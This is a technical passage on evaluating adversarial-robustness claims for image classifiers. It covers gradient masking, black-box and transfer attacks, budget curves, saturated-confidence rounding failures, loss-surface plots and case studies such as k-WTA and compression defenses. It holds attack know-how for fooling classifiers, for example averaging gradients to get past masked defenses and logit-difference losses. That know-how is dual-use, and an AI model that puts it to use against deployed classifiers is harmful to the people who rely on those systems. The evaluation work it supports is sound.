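Label-only attacks can be weak even on ordinary models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) discusses a public leaderboard built on RayS, a strong label-only attack. The leaderboard's robust accuracies tended to be too high, even compared with those in the defenses' original papers. An evaluator therefore learns little when a label-only attack fails to beat PGD.

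### Random sampling

The simplest gradient-free attack tries random points within the perturbation budget and checks whether the model misclassifies any of them. It does no searching, so no form of masking can interfere with it. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each, starting far from the original image and restricting later samples to smaller changes each time the model makes a mistake.

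*Square Attack* distinguishes Square from random sampling because Square builds each change on the earlier ones. Random sampling does not, which makes it extremely weak in high dimensions. In the linear model from the first section, an attacker who chooses every sign correctly changes the total by ε·m·n. If all the weights have the same size, random signs typically change it by only ε·m·√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the random change is typically about 55 times smaller. Fewer than one random draw in ten million would reach a tenth of the best change.

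If random sampling succeeds where PGD fails, something is badly wrong with the PGD run. The evaluator learns very little when random sampling finds nothing. If 100,000 samples all fail, the attacker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 points in the sampled region are adversarial. An ordinary undefended network could pass that test even if PGD can find an adversarial example for every image.

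### Comparing the attacks image by image

Average accuracies can hide the warning sign. In an invented example, a defense correctly classifies 1,000 images when there is no attack. A white-box attack breaks 400 of them and a black-box attack breaks 300. Robust accuracy is therefore 60% under the white-box attack and 70% under the black-box attack, which is the expected order.

Suppose 60 of the 300 images broken by the gradient-free attack survived the white-box attack, which broke 400. Together the attacks have broken 460 of the 1,000 images, so robust accuracy is at most 54%, and the white-box attack missed adversarial examples for at least 60 images. If all 300 had been among the 400, the averages would have been the same, but there would have been no warning sign.

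The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many images are vulnerable, including those neither attack broke. The white-box attack broke 240 of the 300 images that the black-box attack broke, or 80%. If it broke 80% of all vulnerable images, then about 500 images are vulnerable, since it broke 400. The true number is probably higher, because images that are easy for one attack tend to be easy for the other.

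As with FGSM and PGD, evaluators should count an image as fooled if any attack fools it:

robust accuracy = average over images x of [minimum over attacks a of correct(a, x)]

Here correct(a, x) is 1 if the model still answers correctly after attack a on image x, and 0 if not. The common alternative is to average each attack's results over the images and report the lowest average, which would be 60% in the invented example. Carlini and colleagues say the two figures are often very close in practice, so a difference of 6 points would be unusual.

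They advise evaluators to examine the images that only the black-box attack breaks for something they have in common. Evaluators can also compute the white-box attack's own loss on the black-box attack's adversarial example. If that loss is higher than any the white-box attack reached, the white-box attack failed to maximize its loss. If it is lower, the white-box attack was maximizing the wrong quantity.

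The second case can occur with cross-entropy when there are more than two classes. Suppose the model gives the right class 30% and spreads the other 70% evenly over nine classes. The loss is 1.20, but the answer is still right. At another point, the model gives the right class 40% and one wrong class 45%. The loss is 0.92, but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy ranks the first point higher, while an attack that uses the difference between logits, as SPSA does here, ranks the second higher.

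### The RobustBench flag

RobustBench, the public collection of defended models, makes this comparison automatically. AutoAttack runs three gradient-based attacks and then Square, which uses no gradients. Each attack after the first runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. If Square lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points (more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images), the leaderboard marks the evaluation as potentially unreliable.

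This order lets the test compare attacks image by image, because every image that Square breaks is one that the gradient attacks missed. In the invented example, Square would run on the 600 survivors and break 60, lowering robust accuracy by 6 points, which is 30 times the 0.2-point threshold. On Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained model, only SPSA broke two images in 1,000. That difference would exactly equal the threshold and would not be flagged.

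Flagged models stay on the leaderboard, but Croce and colleagues run their own adaptive attacks on them and invite others to do the same. The leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result next to the best known robust accuracy from any attack. When they described the system, the only flagged model was the k-WTA network, which Mahmood and colleagues had reduced to 13.5% accuracy with a transfer attack.

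RobustBench uses the flag only on models that meet its entry restrictions. These exclude models whose gradients are zero by design, models with randomness at test time and models that run an optimization loop for each input. Croce and colleagues chose the restrictions because such defenses often defeat standard attacks without becoming more robust. An evaluator who runs AutoAttack outside RobustBench may be testing one of these excluded kinds of model.

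AutoAttack gained automatic checks in September 2021 for cases where its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to a June 2026 copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. For a randomized defense, however, the program prints only a warning, which *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* calls easy to miss, and suggests a different version of AutoAttack. That version contains only gradient attacks, so it cannot show whether a black-box attack does better.

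### When the black-box attack is too weak

The comparison can detect gradient masking only if the black-box attack is strong enough to beat PGD when gradients are masked. With too few queries, it will do worse than PGD on almost any defense, masked or not.

Uesato and colleagues measured how much the number of allowed queries matters by attacking an undefended ImageNet classifier that is 75% accurate without an attack. They ran three gradient-free attacks, SPSA, NES and ZOO, on 100 images for up to 300 steps, with perturbations of at most 2/255. Natural evolutionary strategies (NES) resembles SPSA but draws its random directions differently, and zeroth-order optimization (ZOO) estimates the slope along one pixel coordinate at a time. The table gives the remaining accuracy (%).

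| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29 | 30 | 72 |
| 512 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With 256 estimates per step, ZOO makes an undefended network look almost completely robust. If the network had instead used a masked defense that was 60% accurate under PGD, ZOO would not have revealed the masking if it left average accuracy above 60%. Carlini and colleagues warn that black-box attacks can require more than 100,000 queries and that SPSA has many settings that are hard to tune.

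Transfer attacks vary just as widely. Mahmood and colleagues gave their attacker between 1% and 100% of the training data and let it query the defense in every case. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) against adversarial examples made by running a version of PGD with momentum on the attacker's substitute model. It covers k-WTA, an undefended network, and ECOC, an ensemble that assigns each class a codeword instead of a single output.

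| Attacker's share of training data | Undefended | ECOC | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3 | 93.3 | 77.5 |
| 25% | 59.7 | 41.4 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 28.1 | 18.5 |
| 75% | 39.2 | 22.9 | 14.9 |
| 100% | 25.9 | 22.9 | 13.5 |

ECOC looks 14 points more robust than no defense against the weakest attacker, but it is 3 points less robust against an attacker with all the training data. For k-WTA, a white-box result of 50% at the same budget would look sound to an evaluator whose attacker had 1% of the training data, and badly wrong to one whose attacker had all of it.

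The choice of attack on the substitute matters as much as the data. With the full training set, the undefended network was 25.9% accurate against the momentum attack but 98.6% accurate against C&W, Carlini and Wagner's strong attack. C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the substitute, and that change may be too small to fool a different model, so a strong white-box attack can transfer poorly.

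Mahmood and colleagues handled this problem by subtracting the undefended network's accuracy from the defense's accuracy under the same attack. Seven of the nine defenses gained less than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 against the attacker with all the training data. Evaluators can also use the undefended network to check a black-box attack. If the attack cannot break that network, its failure against the defense is not evidence of robustness.

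It also helps to know how far a black-box attack usually trails PGD. In Gomes's results, SPSA was 9.5 points weaker than PGD on the PGD-trained model but half a point stronger on Feature Scatter, a defense that masked its gradients. A half-point lead on so few images is too small to be a warning sign, but the absence of the usual gap was a reason for suspicion.

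## What should happen as the attacker's budget grows?

An evaluator can run the same attack at several budgets and plot the robust accuracy at each. Carlini and colleagues consider this curve one of the most useful diagnostics. With the best possible attack, the curve would never rise as the budget grew and would end at zero. If a measured curve rises or ends above zero, the attack missed inputs that would have fooled the model.

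True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows. Measured accuracy can still rise, because evaluators usually run the attack separately at each budget. Suppose the attack leaves 35% accuracy at 8/255 and 40% at 16/255. Both figures may be valid upper bounds, but the true accuracy at 16/255 is at most 35%, so the 40% figure is at least 5 points too high.

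### Why the curve ends at zero

Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let the ℓ∞ budget be 0.5. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the range, so the attacker can change every pixel of any image to 0.5. That turns every test image into the same gray square. The model has to label the square somehow, and its answer is right only for images from one class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so accuracy at this budget is at most 10%. For K balanced classes:

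robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 ≤ 1/K

Answering at random doesn't help. If the model gives the square the label k with probability pₖ, its expected accuracy is the average of the K probabilities, which is 1/K because they add up to 1.

The limit is higher when one class is more common than the others. In the ballot study, the simpler of the two grayscale image sets contains 35,429 blank bubbles and 7,250 filled ones, so a model that labels the gray square "blank" would be right 83% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues attacked 500 images of each class, which lowers the limit to 50%.

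At a budget of 0.5, chance is only an upper limit on accuracy, and a good attack will usually lower accuracy much further than the gray square does. At a budget of 1, or 255/255, the attacker can replace any image with any other. Two pictures are then enough to fool the model on the whole test set: one that it labels "cat" and one that it labels "dog". The attacker replaces every dog with the cat picture and every other image with the dog picture. Accuracy is therefore 0% for any deterministic model that gives at least two different answers. Carlini and colleagues say that accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing at high distortion, and to 0% under an unbounded attack.

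If the budget is large enough for an attacker to replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, a model that labels the result "dog" has made no mistake, so accuracy at this end of the curve tests the attack rather than the model. The budget at which images lose their original meaning depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit after changes of 0.3 per pixel, while changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.

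Similar limits exist for other distance measures. Under the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance), every 28×28 MNIST image lies within 14 (0.5 × √784) of the gray square. Real digits give a tighter limit. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defense can truthfully claim a larger median distance to an adversarial example.

### One healthy curve and several failing ones

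Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples with a budget of 8/255, lowered to 7/255 for pixels that had little influence on the network's answer. Under 20 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 43.65% at 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255, and 0% at 64/255 and 255/255. Accuracy falls steeply beyond the training budget and reaches zero well before the budget is large enough, at about 128/255, to turn any image into a uniform gray square.

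Several of the ballot classifiers behaved very differently. Mahmood and colleagues trained each of six kinds of model on 40×50-pixel grayscale images of bubbles, once on the simpler set and once on a harder set that added 423,703 artificial marks a ballot scanner would find borderline. They then attacked 1,000 ordinary bubbles that the model classified correctly. The table gives robust accuracy (%) for four of the models trained on the harder set, with the CIFAR-10 network for comparison. All the attacks on the ballot models used the cross-entropy loss.

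| Model and attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-reweighted CIFAR-10 network, PGD | – | 43.7 | 10.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, PGD | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| ResNet-20, APGD | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| SimpleCNN (three layers), APGD | 100 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| VGG-16, APGD | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
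| Twins (a vision transformer), APGD | 24.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PGD was no more effective against ResNet-20 with a budget 64 times larger, and APGD became less effective as its budget grew. VGG-16's accuracy fell to 0% at 64/255 and then rose to 45.3%, although every image that fooled it at 64/255 is also allowed at 255/255. SimpleCNN settled at 50%, which is chance for two balanced classes, so it would have passed a test that required only chance-level accuracy.

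ResNet-20 trained on the simpler set was the extreme case. It kept 100% accuracy under PGD, PGD with momentum and APGD at 255/255, a budget that allows any change to the image. FGSM reduced the same network's accuracy to 0%, and a one-step attack beating iterative ones is another warning sign. The FGSM result is odd because the network's gradient was zero at PGD's first step for all 1,000 images. FGSM may have computed its gradient differently.

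A flat stretch in the curve does not always indicate a fault. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the harder set stayed at about 50% from 4/255 to 32/255, whichever loss the attack used, and then fell to 0%. At 4/255 the attack could already make every blank bubble look filled to the classifier, but making filled bubbles look blank took more than 32/255.

### How saturated confidence stopped the attacks

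The failures came from rounding: when a model's two logits are far enough apart, 32-bit arithmetic turns its probabilities into exactly 1 and 0, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The second probability comes from the logits z₁ and z₂:

p₂ = e^z₂ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

For one filled mark, ResNet-20's logits are 49.2 and −48.6. Their exponentials are about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²², and adding the smaller to the larger in 32-bit arithmetic leaves the larger unchanged. The true value of p₂ is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the smallest number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision (about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸), and the computation returned 0.

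A second mark that looked much the same had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. Its p₂ was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which the format can store, and the gradient stayed nonzero. The value of p₂ drops below the smallest full-precision number once the gap between the logits passes about 87. The gap was 98 for the first mark and 37 for the second. NVIDIA graphics chips can make the problem worse by using a less precise number format for some calculations, but Mahmood and colleagues found the problem in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as well.

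Zero gradients explain much of the table. In a separate count on ResNet-20 trained on the harder set, 179 of 1,000 ordinary bubbles had a zero gradient at PGD's first step. That is close to the 16.6% of images that survived PGD at every budget, so the survivors were probably mostly images that the attack never moved. For SimpleCNN, the first-step gradient was zero for 498 of 500 filled bubbles and for none of the blank ones, which fits a curve that stops at 50%. The rising curves are harder to explain. Larger steps may move an image into a region where the model is saturated, which leaves the attack with no gradient to follow out. Random starts do not reliably fix this, because the gradient can also become zero after the first step.

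Mahmood and colleagues repaired the attack by replacing cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits. They adapted this from a loss in AutoAttack, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. The denominator keeps the loss the same when a model multiplies all its logits by a constant. With two classes there is no third-largest logit, so they kept only the numerator. The gradients of this loss with respect to the two logits are always +1 and −1, however confident the model is, and the attack never has to compute a probability.

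With this loss, APGD reduced all 12 grayscale classifiers to 0% accuracy at 255/255, and accuracy never rose as the budget grew. Of the models trained on the harder set, SimpleCNN fell to 0% at 32/255 and VGG-16 at 64/255. ResNet-20 trained on the simpler set kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 and 92.1% at 32/255, then fell to 50% at 64/255. Its cross-entropy curve was implausible at the largest budgets but matched the repaired attack's curve at the budgets an attacker would care about.

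A large budget also exposed the masked defense in *Keep It Real*. At a high budget, 400-step PGD broke every defense in a group of compression-based defenses except the one whose gradient was no better than noise.

### Running the test

Carlini and colleagues advise increasing the budget until accuracy reaches 0%. In *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors*, Cann, Colbert and Amer (2022) stopped at 32/255, where the accuracy of a defense that filters CIFAR-10 images before classification had fallen below the 10% expected by chance. That is reassuring, but it leaves the rest of the curve unmeasured, and VGG-16's curve went wrong only beyond 64/255. Testing at 128/255 and 255/255 is especially useful. At 128/255, the smallest whole step at which every 8-bit image can become the same gray square, accuracy on balanced classes must be no better than chance. At 255/255 it must be 0%, although unbounded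 attacks have sometimes failed to reach 0% even on models that researchers think are robust.

The attack's step size or number of steps has to grow with the budget. Twenty steps of 2/255 move a pixel at most 40/255 from its original value, so an attack that starts from the original image with those settings is no stronger at 255/255 than at 40/255. Its curve would be flat beyond 40/255 on any model, and the evaluator might suspect masking when the only problem was the step size. Carlini and colleagues say that the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size.

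*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (Friedewald, Alla and colleagues, 2026) scales the step size instead, using ten steps of 2.5ε/10 at every budget ε. The total path is 2.5ε, slightly more than the 2ε width of the allowed region. The steps become coarse as ε grows, and at 255/255 each would be about 64/255, so it is worth doubling the number of steps at each budget to see whether accuracy falls further.

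Accuracy can also rise with the attacker's budget because the attack leaves out part of the system. When Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned their altered ballots, ResNet-20's accuracy on blank bubbles was 96.2% at a budget of 16/255 and 99.6% at 32/255. The attack used only the classifier's weights and did not account for the noise from printing and scanning.

Evaluators who compare two curves should check that the budget is measured at the same place for both. Friedewald and colleagues tested a small simulated quantum classifier that detects false data in power-grid measurements, with and without a module that scales its inputs. The module seemed to improve robustness when they fixed the budget on the raw measurements, but the classifier without it looked more robust when they matched a bound on how much change could reach the model's encoder. A module that halves its input also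 halves the attacker's changes, which stretches the curve to the right even if the rest of the model is no harder to fool.

Some evaluators carry results forward as the budget grows. Cann and colleagues count an image that the attack fools at one budget as fooled at every larger one, and Friedewald and colleagues keep the strongest altered input from the smaller budgets. This makes the curve more accurate, because a real attacker could do the same. But the curve can then never rise, so the evaluator loses one of the two checks. VGG-16's curve would end at 0% and show no sign of masking. ResNet-20's APGD curve would stay at or below 16.8%, though it might still fail the check at the end. Evaluators can keep both checks by also reporting the separate runs, as Friedewald and colleagues do in an appendix.

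### Measuring distance instead of success

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD needs a new run for every point on the curve. A minimum-distance attack such as C&W is cheaper, because it searches for the smallest change d that fools the model on each image, and one run gives the whole curve:

robust accuracy at ε = share of images with d > ε

Suppose the smallest changes an attack finds that cause misclassification of five images are 3/255, 5/255, 9/255, 14/255 and 30/255. Robust accuracy is then 80% at 4/255, 60% at 8/255, 20% at 16/255 and 0% at 32/255. The evaluator computes this curve by counting the images whose smallest change exceeds each budget, so it cannot rise either, and only its end point can reveal a fault.

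For fixed-budget attacks, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image to find the smallest budget that succeeds. The evaluator starts with a middle budget, then repeatedly moves to a smaller one if the attack succeeds or a larger one if it fails. Eight runs are enough to search all 255 levels. But the search relies on the assumption that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. On a model like VGG-16, the attack might fail at 128/255 on an image where it would succeed at 64/255, and the search would then move up and never try 64/255. A few runs at fixed budgets can show whether the assumption holds, provided the evaluator doesn't count a success at one budget as a success at larger ones.

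Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance an unbounded attack needs instead of its success rate. The mean or median distance can distinguish a strong defense from a weak one, but the success rate cannot, because it should always be 100%. In the example with five images, the median is 9/255. If the model is right on every unaltered image, the median is also the budget at which accuracy falls to about 50%. The gray square also limits the median. With ten balanced classes, at least 90% of the images are within 0.5 of an input that fools the model, so a reported median ℓ∞ distance above 0.5 must be wrong. An evaluator who wants a success rate can set a distance threshold and count the attack as failing on any image that needs a larger distance.

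### What a healthy curve can hide

To reach 0% at 255/255, an attack only has to find one wrong answer among all possible images. Finding one within 8/255 is much harder, and an attack can manage the first while failing at the second. A small example shows how. Let the input be a single number that the attacker can move by δ, and let the loss be:

L(δ) = 0.2 + 0.04 · δ when δ ≥ −2
L(δ) = 0.12 + 0.4 · (−2 − δ) when δ < −2

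With two classes, the model is wrong once the loss passes 0.69, which happens just beyond δ = −3.4 on the left and δ = 12.3 on the right. PGD starts at δ = 0, where the loss increases to the right, so it moves right, failing at a budget of 8 and succeeding at 13. The accuracy curve never rises and ends at zero, as it should, even though PGD misses the attack on the left that already works at a budget of 4.

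The Twins model did this on real images. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack fell from 24.3% at 4/255 to 0% at 8/255 and stayed there, so it passed both checks. The repaired attack reduced accuracy to 1.1% at 4/255, the smallest budget, so the cross-entropy attack had overstated robustness there by 23 points.

For this reason, *Keep It Real* draws too strong a conclusion from its results. The paper argues that changing the budget does not affect masking, and it treats the accuracy that the compression defenses regain at smaller budgets as genuine robustness. One of these defenses kept 19.22% accuracy at 4/255. But the paper also reports signs of some masking in that defense's loss, and a collapse at a high budget cannot show how much of the 19.22% a better attack would remove.

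Larger errors are possible at the standard budget of 8/255. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) studied attacks that try to lower the right class's logit and raise a wrong one's at the same time. If one logit's gradient is much larger than the other's, the attack effectively follows only that one. The paper's attack works on a single logit for its first 20 steps and on both for the remaining 80. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 under PGD and under this attack.

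| Defense | PGD | Attack on each logit in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.1 | 45.1 |
| Feature Scatter | 69.4 | 42.2 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2 | 39.4 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.6 | 39.9 |

Robust accuracy measured with PGD was 21 to 28 points too high on these models, even with 100 steps and five restarts. PGD may still reduce accuracy to 0% at a large budget, because an attack that follows one logit can change the prediction if the perturbation is large enough.

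Two defenses that passed the test show that the curve is a poor guide to the size of the error. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* reports accuracies of 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and 0% for an unbounded attack. Its accuracy at 8/255 is almost the same as the 43.65% that Zhang and colleagues measured, but its curve falls much more slowly. The model may be more robust at large budgets, or the attack may be weaker there, for instance because its step size suits 8/255 better. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on this model and by 1.9 on Zhang and colleagues'.

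The test can also flag an evaluation whose result at the claimed budget is sound. Under the cross-entropy loss, five of the 12 ballot classifiers kept more than 45% accuracy at 255/255. At 8/255, the repaired attack lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only one of these five, the ResNet-20 trained on the harder set, whose accuracy fell from 30.4% to 0%.

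## What can a picture of the loss surface show?

Comparing accuracy figures can show that an attack fell short but not why. A picture of the loss surface can sometimes show the cause. To make one, an evaluator changes a single image by many different amounts in two directions and plots the model's loss at each point.

### Making the picture

The height of the surface at the point (a, b) is:

L(x + a·d₁ + b·d₂, y)

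Here x is the original image and y is its correct label. The directions d₁ and d₂ are lists with one number per pixel value.

1. Pick an image x that the model classifies correctly.
2. Pick d₁. The usual choice is the sign of the loss gradient at x, a list of +1s and −1s that gives the direction in which FGSM moves.
3. Pick d₂. Common choices are a random list of +1s and −1s, or a direction at right angles to d₁.
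4. Pick a range for a and b that matches the budget, compute the loss on a grid of points, and plot it as a height.

A grid of 50 × 50 points takes 2,500 runs of the model.

If both directions consist of +1s and −1s, a and b are amounts of pixel change. The FGSM image for a budget of 8/255 lies at a = 8/255, b = 0. Where a and b are both nonzero, the two changes add up in some pixels and partly cancel in others, so the largest change to any pixel is |a| + |b|. The points within the budget therefore form a diamond inside the square grid. At the corner where a and b both equal 8/255, some pixels have changed by 16/255, so a high loss there is not evidence about robustness at 8/255.

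The evaluator can also set d₁ = x′ − x, where x′ is an adversarial example that another attack has found. The original image is then at a = 0 and the adversarial example at a = 1. If a black-box attack found x′ and PGD did not, the picture may show the dip or plateau that kept PGD from reaching x′.

### What the common shapes suggest

A smooth loss surface gives a gradient-based attack useful gradients, whether or not the model is robust. Gomes made a simpler, one-dimensional plot of the loss along the gradient direction, averaged over several images. The loss rose quickly and stayed high for an undefended model, and rose much less for a robust one. The curves differed in height but were both smooth, so an attack that follows the gradient should do about as well as it can against either model.

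On the masked models, the loss rose sharply close to the image and then dropped just as quickly. This shape fits the behavior of the model trained on FGSM examples at 16/255, which was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Doubling the attack's budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the model's accuracy from 77.0% to 88.5%. The longer step in the gradient direction carried the attack further past the peak, to where the loss was lower.

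*SORA* reports a similar shape in models after catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, the surface had a bump near the original image and flattened out farther along the FGSM direction. Ordinary training also distorted the surface near the image, but not in a consistent pattern.

A peak like this suggests moving away from the original image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this after plotting the loss of an ImageNet network trained on one-step adversarial examples. For d₂, they used the gradient sign of a second network whose adversarial examples also fooled the first, so the plot included a direction they knew could fool the network. The plot showed a sharp bend in the loss near the image, which misleads one-step attacks. They then used half the perturbation budget for a random step and the other half for a one-step attack. The network's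 error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% under a two-step iterative attack.

The random move also strengthened the attack on the other four networks tested, including three undefended ones. On the undefended version of the same architecture, the error rate rose from 69.6% to 80.0%. A modest gain from a random first move is therefore normal, and only a large one suggests masking.

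A plateau is harder to interpret. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) treats a flatter surface as a sign of greater robustness, since an attacker may need a larger change to raise the loss. That is correct if the surface is flat in every direction across the whole budget. But the loss surface would also look flat for the ballot classifiers whose confidence rounded to exactly 1, because their cross-entropy loss is exactly zero around many images. Plotting the difference between the logits as well should distinguish the two cases, since that difference keeps changing after the probabilities stop.

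When a loss surface has dense spikes, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. k-WTA, the defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer, produces these spikes by design. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019), which introduced it, plots its highly irregular surface on a 50 × 50 grid next to a much smoother one for an ordinary network, and presents the irregularity as the reason the defense resists gradient-based attacks. This explanation is right, but it describes gradient masking. The plot shows that gradients will not lead an attacker to adversarial examples, which may still exist.

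*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined the same defense at a much finer scale, changing the input by at most 0.1% along one random direction. At that scale, the spikes appeared as plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and each gradient was valid only on its own plateau.

The remedy was to average the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image, spread widely enough to cover many plateaus. After 100 steps of this attack, the defense's accuracy at 8/255 was 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it. Its designers had reported 13.1% and 50.0%.

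### Telling randomness from roughness

A defense that uses randomness will look spiky even if the model underneath is smooth, because neighboring points on the grid get different random draws. Suppose the loss at each point has a standard deviation of about 0.3 across draws, while the average loss rises by 0.5 from one side of a 50-point grid to the other. The average then rises by only about 0.01 between neighboring points, but the noise makes them differ by about 0.4, which hides the slope in the picture.

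Three plots can separate the two causes. The first uses the defense as it is. The second fixes the random seed so that every point gets the same draw. If this makes the surface smooth, the spikes came from the randomness; otherwise, something in the model itself is causing them. The third plot averages the loss over many draws to approximate the surface that an attack using EoT climbs. In the example, averaging 100 draws per point would reduce the noise from 0.3 to 0.03, making the overall rise of 0.5 visible, but would take 250,000 runs of the model. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) made their plots in this order for a randomized defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

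The plot with a fixed seed shows one version of the defense, which may be easier to attack than the random one. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured the difference for three randomized defenses in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. For two of them, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust, as long as the first averaged over at least five noisy copies of each image. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with three.

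Carlini and colleagues recommend the same procedure for the attack itself. If an attack fails even with the randomness fixed, it is probably broken. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually bring the randomness back and check that the success rate begins to fall.

### Rough surfaces and measured accuracy

A picture of the loss surface is most convincing when an attack has already shown that the claimed robustness is false. Adversarial logit pairing was a defense that trained a model to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. Its designers claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 16/255 against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced this to 0.6% with an attack that produced the intended wrong class 98.6% of the time. The designers replied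 that their figures came from different, unreleased models.

Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 had already lowered accuracy substantially when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss along the gradient sign and a random direction. The defended model's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an undefended model's, with lower loss close to the image. That helps explain why the attack needed more steps on the defended model. Because the difference appeared only sometimes, an evaluator who plotted just a few images might have seen nothing unusual.

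Comparing two training runs of the same method is cleaner. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's outputs on clean and adversarial images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and changed only the random seed. One run had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD and 10.42% under AutoAttack, and its loss surface was very rugged.

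The runs shared an architecture, a training recipe and plotting directions, so masking is the most likely cause of the difference in their surfaces. The masking could also be detected without the picture, because Square alone reduced the second model's accuracy to 12.15%, far below the PGD result. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if the gap between PGD and Square was at least 8 points, and found masking in seven of ten runs with these settings.

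### The compression study

*Keep It Real* uses a loss surface for the harder task of showing that masking does *not* explain a gain in robustness. Its central claim, tested on ImageNet, is that defenses which compress and reconstruct images are harder to attack when the reconstructions look realistic, with plausible detail invented by the compression model. One of the compression models, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. Under a 400-step PGD attack at 4/255, a ResNet-50 classifying CRDR's reconstructions was 7.68% accurate at low realism and 19.22% accurate at high realism.

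For its noise control, the study replaced the gradient of Hyperprior, a compression model not trained for realism, with random numbers. Accuracy was 79.20% without an attack, 78.92% after 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, and 79.22% with the random gradient. It fell to 0.98% under BPDA, which used the gradient of a small network trained to imitate Hyperprior.

This control works well for detecting a completely useless gradient, but it would miss partial masking. The study did not report the control for CRDR. PGD greatly reduced CRDR's accuracy, so CRDR's gradient clearly carried some information and the control could have shown little.

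For CRDR, the study plotted the loss surface instead. The surfaces were spiky at both realism settings. The standard deviation of the loss over the plotted area was 0.3343 at low realism and 0.3156 at high realism, compared with 0.0544 for the classifier alone. The researchers concluded that both versions mask their gradients to a similar degree, and that realism therefore improves robustness directly.

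The standard deviation of the loss measures how widely its values spread, not how rough the surface is. A smooth plane that rises from 0 to 1 across the grid has a standard deviation of 0.29, and so does a surface that jumps between 0 and 0.58 from each point to the next. PGD would climb the plane easily but make no progress on the jagged surface.

The choice of images is also a problem, because the study plotted surfaces for successful PGD attacks, while the disputed accuracy comes from images on which PGD failed. The surface around those images could be much rougher, or it could be smooth and low, as it would be if the defense worked.

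Another experiment in the same study tests whether realism adds masking. The attacker leaves the defense's realism setting unchanged but computes gradients through a copy with a different setting. Against low-realism CRDR at 8/255, the defense's own gradients gave the strongest attack, leaving 8.60% accuracy. High-realism CRDR kept 24.32% accuracy when attacked with its own gradients, but only 21.18% when attacked with those of a less realistic copy. The same pattern appeared with a vision transformer as the classifier, where the two figures for high-realism CRDR were 17.02% and 13.86%. If an altered copy's gradients give a stronger attack than the defense's own, the defense is masking gradients to some extent, and here only the high-realism version did so. The effect is about 3 points, too small to explain the whole gain.

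The number of attack steps matters more. The table shows the accuracy (%) of CRDR on 5,000 images.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
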